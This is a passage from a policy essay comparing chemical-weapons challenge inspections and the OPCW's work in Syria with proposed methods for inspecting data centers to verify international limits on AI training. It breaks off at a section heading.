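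Fear of damaging relations with Russia is the weakest explanation for the Russian cases. By March 2026 the five European governments had publicly accused Russia of killing a man with a banned poison, and a request for an inspection would probably not have made relations much worse. Fear of damaging relations with other members is more plausible. Many developing countries regard challenge inspections as a last resort, and India has compared a request to entering someone else's house, which should never become "casual, routine, repetitive".

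None of this explains Cuba's case very well. Cuba had no laboratory at stake in the dispute and had strong reasons to embarrass Washington. Perhaps it was not confident enough in its accusation to have inspectors test it, or it expected the United States to refuse an inspection.

### A silent deterrent or a lapsed right

Challenge inspections may deter cheating without ever being used, because governments know that inspectors could arrive anywhere within days. The record can't settle whether they do, since a violation that never happened leaves no evidence. But the threat of inspection did not deter Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013. Nor did it deter Russia, if the accusations against it are true.

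This reading is more believable for large programs. A government considering a secret factory for tonnes of nerve agent would be in the situation described in the table's top row, where a challenge inspection is easily worth requesting. Even then, routine inspections and other countries' satellites may deter it as much as the threat of a challenge inspection does.

The governments that value the deterrent most never thought it could last without use. Britain argued in the convention's early years that deterrence would be more effective if members regularly used challenge inspections wherever they had serious concerns. Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts expected the provisions to lose all political credibility unless somebody used them soon, but nobody did. Bertha adds that each year without a challenge inspection raises expectations of the first one and increases the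 political and media attention it will attract. In the rule, this means C keeps growing. An inconclusive first inspection would now damage the accuser, and probably the procedure as well.

States still have the legal right to request a challenge inspection. Three review conferences, in 2003, 2008 and 2013, told the OPCW to stay ready for one, and it still trains for them. In May 2025 it rehearsed challenge scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But by the end of that month, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies for the teams. The OPCW also had no dependable way to fly a team out at short notice. Tucker's workshop raised this problem in 2002, with a fictional inspection that needed 30 inspectors when two airlines each had only ten free seats per flight.

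The second reading, that the right to request a challenge inspection has lapsed in practice, therefore fits better when the suspected violation is small or the evidence lies elsewhere, as in nearly every accusation of the past decade. The right could still be worth using against a large hidden factory, if a government were willing to be the first to use it.

Some states have tried to make a first request easier. In 1989, during the negotiations, Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections that any member could request anywhere without alleging a breach. Developing countries thought these were too close to challenge inspections and did not want more visits to their factories. In 2000 South Africa suggested a purely technical inspection, between a routine inspection and a challenge inspection. Both ideas would have cut C and D sharply, because a clean report would not embarrass a state that had made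 no accusation.

Asada proposed a way to make challenge inspections seem less hostile without changing the treaty. One member could request an inspection of a friendly member over a minor technical question, since the treaty allows inspections to clear up "any questions" about possible non-compliance. The inspection would not catch a violator, but it would make the next request seem less hostile. In the two decades since, no government has tried this.

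## Syria: the same inspectors under a hostile and a willing government

The milder alternatives to a challenge inspection have been tested longest in Syria. For eleven years OPCW inspectors dealt with the government of Bashar al-Assad, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid American bombing and kept part of its arsenal. Since early 2025 they have dealt with the government of the rebels who overthrew him in December 2024, and this government wants to get rid of the weapons.

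### How Syria joined

Before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, no treaty stopped it from making and storing chemical weapons, and the OPCW had no right to inspect anything there. Syria had accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. UN investigators got in by invitation. In March 2013 Syria asked the UN Secretary-General to look into an attack that it blamed on rebels, then argued for months about where else the team could go. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the city's outskirts, and killed roughly 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The investigators confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets.

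The United States prepared air strikes, but Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The two powers agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September. Syria joined the convention the same day, under pressure from both, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Like Iraq in 1991, Syria consented under threat. Its legal position was arguably stronger than Iraq's, because the Security Council had not authorized the threatened strikes. Syria might therefore have invoked the Vienna Convention's rule on treaties obtained by unlawful threats. It never did, and it would have gained little by doing so, because the Council soon bound it separately.

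Two decisions of 27 September 2013 set the terms for Syria's chemical disarmament. The OPCW's Executive Council ordered Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and all its chemical weapons by mid-2014. Inspectors could enter any site in the country, and they had to visit any site that another member identified as part of the chemical weapons program unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. This gave other members much of what a challenge inspection offers without requiring them to make a formal accusation.

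Hours later the Security Council made these terms binding in Resolution 2118. It decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke them, but any specific measure would need another vote, which Russia could veto. Syria's main reason to comply was therefore the American threat.

### Removing the declared stockpile

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The convention forbids members to hand chemical weapons to anyone else, so Resolution 2118 had to permit other countries to take them away. Danish and Norwegian ships collected the most dangerous chemicals from the port of Latakia between January and 23 June 2014. The crew of the American ship Cape Ray neutralized about 600 tonnes at sea that summer, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest by January 2016. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had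 declared.

The threat of force led the Syrian government to give up a large chemical arsenal during a civil war, when it had probably just used chemical weapons. But the inspectors could count only the weapons that the government showed them.

### How access eroded

In 2014 the OPCW began to find gaps in Syria's account of its program. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times over the following years, adding, for example, a plant for producing the toxin ricin. Meanwhile the attacks continued, often with chlorine, and the OPCW and the UN created four special teams.

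| Team | Created | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014 | Is Syria's declaration complete? | Raised 26 issues, of which 7 are closed. A new Office of Special Missions took over its work in June 2025. |
| Fact-Finding Mission | 2014 | Did someone use chemical weapons in a particular incident? | Still at work in 2026 |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, run with the UN | 2015 | Who was responsible? | Closed in November 2017 |
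| Investigation and Identification Team | 2018 | Who was responsible, where the joint body had issued no report? | Five reports on seven incidents by January 2026 |

The joint body closed because Russia vetoed three attempts to extend it in October and November 2017. Russia cast the first veto two days before the investigators blamed Assad's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. OPCW members then bypassed the Security Council at a special session in June 2018, where no state had a veto, and gave the OPCW its own team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Syria refused to deal with the team, which worked from interviews abroad, satellite images and laboratory results. By the time Assad fell, it had blamed his forces in three reports and the Islamic State group in one.

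Syria could do more to frustrate the declaration team, whose work depended on visits and on talks with Syrian officials. From April 2021 the OPCW could not arrange a 25th round of these talks, because Syria would not give the team's lead technical expert a visa. The round had still not taken place in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. Syria admitted only a reduced team, for about a week in January 2023 and another in April. Japan's representative told the Security Council that a reduced team without technical talks could "never be considered sufficient", while Iran cited the two visits as proof of cooperation.

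In November 2018 inspectors detected a chemical from the convention's second list, which includes ingredients of nerve agents, at Barzah, the research centre where no member had requested a challenge inspection. Nearly five years later Syria had still not sufficiently explained the finding.

The OPCW's strongest penalty had little effect on a government that was already hiding weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the conference of members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

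### After Assad

By 2025 the OPCW had information that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in the program. According to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025), inspectors returned in March 2025 and visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus on their first two trips, and the new authorities gave them all the support they needed. Inspectors have kept a presence in the country since October 2025, apart from an interruption in the spring of 2026.

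The early finds were mostly traces. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in the samples. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. Samples from another site, visited in November 2025, showed signs of nerve agent. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that after a year in which inspectors visited 20 sites and took 19 samples, at least two of the sites visited in 2025 might be ones Syria should have declared.

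The new government also lost some of the evidence. In August 2025 experts from Assad's program told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, which might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors could not visit immediately because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The next day officials told them that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where the inspectors then saw what may have been parts of them. The army opened an investigation. Assad's government had also moved cylinders without permission, after the 2018 Douma attack. This time the officials in Damascus seem to have been sincere, but they did not control the base.

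War in the region drove the inspectors out on 17 March. They resumed work in April, and at the start of May a team set out for high-priority undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents at several of the sites. Syria counted 54 bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with materials for making sarin, according to Karabacak's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026). Syria also said it had detained 18 people over the program, including senior officers. Some of the rockets were the same type that hit Ghouta in 2013.

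Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were empty, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026) stresses. Some news reports of "lethal" weapons therefore overstate what Syria has destroyed so far. Britain told the Security Council in July 2023 that several hundred tons of agent were unaccounted for, and inspectors have not reported finding anywhere near that much.

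### Consent and information

| | Under Assad | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified destruction | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities | 42 empty bombs by the end of August 2026 |
| Changes to the declaration | More than a dozen, over several years | Additions in June 2026, within weeks of the main find |
| Issues closed on the OPCW's list of 26 | 7 | None by May 2026 |
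| Evidence lost | Cylinders from Douma, moved without permission | 75 cylinders, reportedly scrapped |

Assad's hostile government gave up far more chemical weapons material by weight, but only what it had chosen to declare. The willing government that replaced it has helped inspectors find what Assad held back, but has been much less able to establish how much there was. Answering OPCW questions, such as what became of a batch of nerve agent, requires a record or a witness, and the new officials did not run the program.

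Inspectors had been entitled to enter any site since 2013, so legal rights explain none of the difference. But the government later stopped obstructing them, and people and papers from the old program became available. These changes came together, so separating their effects is partly guesswork, but the order of events helps. In the first year inspectors visited 20 sites without obstruction and found traces, but no hidden munitions. They learned about the Aleppo cylinders from former officials. By March 2026 Syria had also handed over 37 boxes holding more than 57,000 pages, and the munitions were found in May.

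This sequence suggests that information mattered more than access, but security may explain it instead. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Syria and the OPCW were already discussing visits to priority sites near Latakia in January 2026, when the OPCW had barely begun to read the contents of the boxes. Some of these sites were dangerous, and the inspectors might have found the weapons a year earlier if they had been able to travel there safely. The OPCW has not published what led it to each site.

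A rough calculation shows what information is worth to inspectors who can go anywhere. Suppose 4 of 100 suspected sites hold hidden weapons, and inspectors visit 20 sites at random. Their chance of missing all four is:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 40 per cent

They would find fewer than one of the four on average. If a former official could name the right 20 sites, they would find all four with the same number of visits. Even drawing up the list of 100 takes information, since without any the inspectors would be choosing among every building in Syria.

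But information also depends on the host's consent. The government chose to hand over the boxes, and former officials could talk without fear of Assad's police. A host can admit inspectors and still withhold what it knows, as Assad did at the sites he declared. In 2002, after years of concealment, Iraq admitted UNMOVIC almost everywhere but could not produce the records that would have proved it had disarmed.

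Attributing attacks needed the least consent. Investigators named those responsible while Syria kept them out, because victims had fled abroad and could testify there. A hidden stockpile leaves far fewer witnesses than an attack does. The investigators began their fifth inquiry, into a 2016 chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita, in March 2024, when Assad was still in power. The new government then gave them access to its territory and to original documents, and in January 2026 they blamed Assad's air force.

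Syria may also be an unusually favorable example of a willing host. Its new rulers are exposing a program that their enemies ran and used to kill their supporters, so each discovery strengthens their case against Assad. A government that revealed its own secret weapons would have to admit that it had lied, and its officials might go to prison. Inspectors are therefore likely to learn more from a new government than from an old one that has changed its mind.

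### Running out of money

By late 2026, the inspectors' main obstacle had become a lack of money rather than the host government. The OPCW had not received about a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and had used up an €8 million reserve, according to Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year. If he is right, the unpaid €13.6 million was roughly two-thirds of the shortfall.

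Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's Director-General in July, warned in early October that deployments to Syria might suffer. On 20 November she told staff that operational work, including those deployments, would pause in December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she asked every division to stop operational work on 1 December.

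The pause came even though governments have given generously to a separate trust fund for Syria. Britain has contributed £3.5 million since Assad fell, and the OPCW announced another €1.4 million from Germany on the day Dallafior wrote to her staff (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*). In September the American delegate told the Security Council that the fund covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027 (United Nations, 2026, *The situation in the Middle East*). But according to Dallafior, voluntary contributions only "partly" pay for the deployments. The rest presumably comes from the regular budget, which pays for the OPCW's permanent staff and laboratory.

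Inspectors were already working slowly. They visited just over 20 sites between March 2025 and May 2026, and at that rate first visits to 100 sites would take five to six years. Syria says Israeli air strikes have also forced the cancellation of some visits. A longer wait gives evidence more time to disappear, as it did near Aleppo, where inspectors arrived five months after the experts' tip.

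## What an inspection of a data center would check and expose

The bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 had been there since before Assad fell. A forbidden AI training run would leave much less behind. Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. When the run ends, the chips are used for other work, leaving a file of weights. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

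A limit on AI training means little unless outsiders can check the chips and what they are doing. Existing rules rely on companies' own figures. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. Rival governments are unlikely to accept each other's word. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) notes that a treaty's political chances can depend on whether anyone can verify it.

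One of the strictest proposals is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Inspectors would check declared sites continuously.

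### The visit, step by step

Suppose a member of such a treaty has declared a site with 20,000 H100s and says it uses them only for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Before the visit, the host sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. These preparations come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study of how the United States could check where exported chips end up.

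Inspectors confirm the location by going there. Between visits, a trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Ansari rates the software method as near-term. The method cannot detect chips stored in a warehouse, and a host that took over one of the servers could fake the timing.

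Next they read the power meter. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), so this one should draw about 20. A reading of 30 would suggest chips missing from the list. Inspectors can do this rough check now. Telling training from other heavy computing is harder. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), two meter readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real site with thousands of chips, and it also flags other workloads with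 a similar power pattern.

To count the chips, inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers against the list. If 200 of the 20,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Serial number labels can be copied, though. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels to fool inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials and test that the equipment works. A better test uses the secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The inspector sends a random number and the chip signs it with the key, which a dummy can't do. This test is less convincing to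 a government that distrusts the manufacturer, as China might distrust Nvidia. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready today, though it takes a lot of labor. Sampling from a list can't find unlisted chips, so inspectors still need to walk the building and read the meter.

The connections between chips indicate whether a site could carry out large training runs. These runs need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly at very high speeds, while inference needs much less communication between chips. The draft treaty would cap connection speeds to allow inference but prevent large training runs. Inspectors can already trace cables and count switches, but Ansari calls limits built into the chips speculative, and found no published estimate of what cap would block frontier training while sparing ordinary scientific computing. Cabling is becoming weaker evidence because startups have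 trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Inspectors can also sample the logs that cloud companies already keep for billing, which record who used which chips and for how long. But the host writes these logs and could falsify them. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves the site. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but months later they could pick some at random and demand the original records. If the host had changed a record, it would no longer match its hash. Checking 3,200 records would give a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that falsified one in a thousand, however much traffic there was. The device exists only as a design, though its designers think a small team could build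 a demonstration version in a few months. It also would not detect work whose results never leave the building.

A sensor on the chips could cover some of that gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip, recorded its normal permitted work, and then looked for anything different. The system caught all 188 bursts of hidden training mixed into that work, typically within three seconds. It depends on an honest first recording, because if the host trains a model during that recording, the system can later fail to flag hidden training.

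The last step is to re-run part of a declared computation. The host would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first with the logged data, and check whether they get the second. Ansari lists this among the methods that still need research. Chips do not always produce the same result twice, so a small mismatch could come from the hardware or from a false declaration. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared work took place, and the host could have done other work alongside it.

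A power meter is much more useful if inspectors can also re-run the declared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that an operator could hide work worth at least 41 per cent of a machine's declared capacity from a perfect power meter. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the tightest conditions, the operator could hide at most about 6 per cent.

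In 2026, inspectors could confirm where the site is, what hardware it holds and roughly how hard that hardware is working, but they could not yet prove what it had computed. The tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that counters inside the chips, which would record the number of operations directly, need another 18 months to four years of development and then about four years to spread.

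### What the host would give away

| Step | What else the inspectors could learn |
|---|---|
| Location and power | How much computing the country can call on, and when it is busy |
| Counting chips | Layout, spare capacity, how often hardware fails |
| Links | How the company builds its largest machines |
| Logs | Who the customers are and what they ask |
| Re-running work | Model weights, training data and methods |

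The weights are the most valuable item, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Training methods are worth nearly as much to a competitor, and inspectors might learn some of them without touching a computer. Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of hidden compute that researchers have reconstructed the structure of AI models from the magnetic field around a chip. A probe that can tell training from inference may therefore reveal more than intended.

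The hashing design also puts customers' data at risk, because the host has to keep the original traffic, including what people typed to chatbots, for as long as the agreement requires. Inspectors would see little or none of it, but the archive would attract thieves and the host's own police.

Military and intelligence work is the hardest case, because it can run on the same machines as a public chatbot. A government might let inspectors count its chips but refuse to show them which halls its intelligence agency rents. Site plans also help anyone choosing targets, so the government would face the same trade-off between transparency and security that Iraq did.

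Companies would resist too. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He would limit data center inspections to the largest clusters.

### Daley's test

In a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a national security website, Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. The article starts with the 1963 test-ban talks, where Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors could determine whether a tremor was a bomb or an earthquake, but they could also spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

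Daley's answer for AI is "filterability", which has two requirements. The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, by technical means as well as by the inspecting body's rules. The inspected state must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of relying only on a promise to ignore secrets.

The second demand goes further than the managed access of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a host little means of checking what inspectors took away. UNSCOM would have fallen far short of it, since Iraq could not know what the hidden antennas were sending or who read the transcripts. The hashing device comes close to meeting it for the cables it monitors, because the host gets its own copy of the signal sent to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only hashes.

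Filtered evidence can still reveal secrets. A series of reports saying "no violation" might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially to someone who combines them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Better AI will also extract more information from old records. Deleting records on a schedule would reduce that risk, but inspectors could not re-examine an old case when new evidence appeared. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state. Researchers are working on the problem, and more than 100 attended a workshop in May 2026 on getting trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them (FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*).

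### Why delay matters differently

Like a chemical weapons plant, a data center is large and hard to move, and its heavy electricity use makes it easier to find than a plant. But traces of nerve agent can remain in a plant's drains for years, while chips keep no such residue of past work, and the host can switch them from training to inference before inspectors get inside.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 20,000 of them can do 2 × 10¹⁹. At that speed the site would reach the draft treaty's limit in:

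10²⁴ / (2 × 10¹⁹) = 50,000 seconds ≈ 14 hours

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after they land. In that time, with its chips at top speed, this site could do nearly eight times the forbidden amount of computation. Real training runs are slower, but even at a seventh of that speed the site would pass the limit before the inspectors got in. The host could then send the finished model elsewhere. Sending a model the size of Llama 3, which is 810 gigabytes, would take about 65 seconds over a single 100-gigabit line, a common size at data centers.

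The result depends heavily on the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same site would need at least 58 days to reach it, so a five-day wait would matter much less.

Delay also damages some evidence more than others. Five days is a short time to remove 20,000 chips and install convincing dummies, so a wait at the gate does little harm to the chip count. It could ruin the evidence of what the chips were doing, as the waits outside Iraqi ministries may have ruined documents. But if the inspectors already hold hashes of the logs, the host gains almost nothing by keeping them outside. Instruments installed in advance are therefore more useful than surprise when inspecting a data center.

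### A managed-access visit

Suppose the 20,000 chips stand in 20 halls of 1,000, and two of the halls do military work. A visit could go like this:

1. Long before anyone suspects anything, both sides install the power meter, the hashing devices and cameras aimed at the chips, and the host receives a copy of everything they record. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think both sides could be watching the entrances jointly in under two years.
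2. When inspectors arrive, the host stops moving hardware and changing cables but keeps serving its customers. The inspectors leave their phones at the gate and use tools that both sides have examined.
3. In the 18 ordinary halls, the host switches off the screens and covers everything on the racks except the serial numbers. The inspectors choose 300 chips, and each one signs a random number.
4. The inspectors choose hashes, and the host takes the original records to a sealed room. Computers that both sides have checked compare the records, re-run some of the work and report only a pass or a fail. Then both sides watch the computers being wiped.
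5. For each military hall, the host can accept the same checks, cut the hall's fast links to the rest of the site, or switch its chips off while the inspectors watch the meter.
6. The report covers only items agreed in advance, such as the number of chips, the power reading and the samples that failed. The host reads it before it leaves the site and can add objections, but cannot delete anything.

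A cheat would look for an opening in step 5. The stricter the limit on training, the less the host can keep private. A thousand H100s running alone could do 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days, so cutting the links would not prevent cheating under the draft treaty. Under a limit of 10²⁶, they would need more than three years, and the host could reasonably keep the hall private.

A chip without power computes nothing, and an inspector can confirm that it is off without learning what it did before. An idle chemical laboratory, by contrast, may still hide a flask of sarin. Scher and colleagues' draft falls back on switching chips off whenever other checks fall short. The draft would also let sensitive sites accept more automatic monitoring in exchange for fewer visits by foreigners. A government might still refuse to switch off a hall in the middle of a crisis, when its rivals would most want to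 look inside.

The sealed room is the weakest part of the design because the methods it relies on for re-running computations are not ready. Everything in step 1 also requires the host's help years in advance, so a state outside the agreement would have none of it in place.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw some 10 megawatts, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Satellites can spot their unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure is based on a single study using public data, in which a computer program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below it. Intelligence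 agencies may do better. If the owner does try to hide the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be missing after a thorough search. The most likely hiding places are underground or inside ordinary industrial buildings. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed much less likely, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand.

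## Routes to a data center in a state that has not joined

Suppose intelligence agencies find an undeclared data center in a state that never joined the agreement. Nobody has installed power meters or hashing devices there, and the government has no duty to admit inspectors. Such a state matters even if most AI computing happens elsewhere, because its developers could catch up during a halt. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

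Governments have five ways to put pressure on such a state, and only some of them get an inspector inside.

| Route | Who authorizes it | Access it gives | If the state refuses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in return for benefits | The state itself, by joining | Whatever the agreement provides | It goes without the benefits | Established law and practice for nuclear technology; a proposal for AI |
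| Inspection as a condition of chip sales | The exporting government, with the consent of the buyer and the host | Short visits to named buyers | Its companies lose access to chips | Law and practice in the United States |
| Security Council order | Nine Council members, with no veto | Whatever the Council orders | Sanctions or force, usually after another vote | Law, but never used for AI |
| Sanctions or export cut-offs | Each coalition government, under its own law | None directly | The cut-off continues | Law and practice for chips; a proposal as a way to win inspections |
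| Sabotage or attack | The attacker | None | The attacker may strike again | Practice against nuclear sites; a proposal for data centers |

### Membership in return for benefits

The nuclear system has long rewarded states for accepting inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further, giving up uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. It also accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules.

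MIRI's draft makes access to AI chips the main reward for joining. Members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Outsiders could still rent chips located in member states, under monitoring, unless the members decided to stop that too. Renting weakens the reward, because a government that can rent computing power has less reason to join.

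Chips make a good reward because they wear out or become outdated within a few years, so a member that cheats risks losing its next delivery. But a state could join, use chipmaking machines to build its own chip industry, and then leave. The draft therefore requires both the United States and China to approve every transfer of such machines, even between members.

Security guarantees are less likely to persuade a state. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later. Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003 to improve relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. The promises to Ukraine did not commit anyone to fight for it, so an alliance that did might be more convincing, but few governments would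 offer one in exchange for data center inspections.

A state can also accept inspectors without joining a treaty. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and its disputed status would complicate membership. Such an arrangement could also suit other governments that would accept inspections but not the political consequences of joining.

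### Inspection as a condition of chip sales

The United States already inspects some foreign buyers of American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, carries out more than a thousand end-use checks a year, some before it licenses an export and others after the goods arrive. Officers posted to American embassies do many of these checks, looking at the goods and asking what the buyer uses them for.

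These officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's agreement. Under a 2004 understanding with China, the Chinese commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China allowed no checks for more than two years.

In October 2022 the bureau said that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods slower and harder. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, which means exporters need a license to sell to the company, and the bureau often refuses one. China began allowing checks again, and that December the bureau took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still blocking checks.

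The two outcomes show that this pressure depends on how much the target has left to lose. Chinese companies still wanted American goods, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions. The penalty also falls on the company, which may have been willing to admit the inspectors.

A check shows that the goods are at the address on a given day, but not what the chips computed or who rented them over the internet. The Super Micro case, with its alleged dummy servers, suggests that even a count of the goods can be wrong. The bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, and some of them covered several countries.

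An American export license could require the buyer to accept power meters, logs and regular visits before any chips shipped. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It attached security and reporting conditions, although there was no AI agreement for either country to join.

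Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members introduced their own version the same month. It would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. It had not become law by the start of 2026. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the renting of controlled chips from abroad, a gap that visits to buyers cannot close.

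China's reaction shows a risk in building checks into chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, citing the American proposals, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that it did. Buyers that suspect a hidden switch will look for other suppliers, and those that find them will escape end-use checks. But for states that depend on imported chips, a condition of sale is the most practical route, because it needs no treaty and the seller can set the terms in advance.

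### An order from the Security Council

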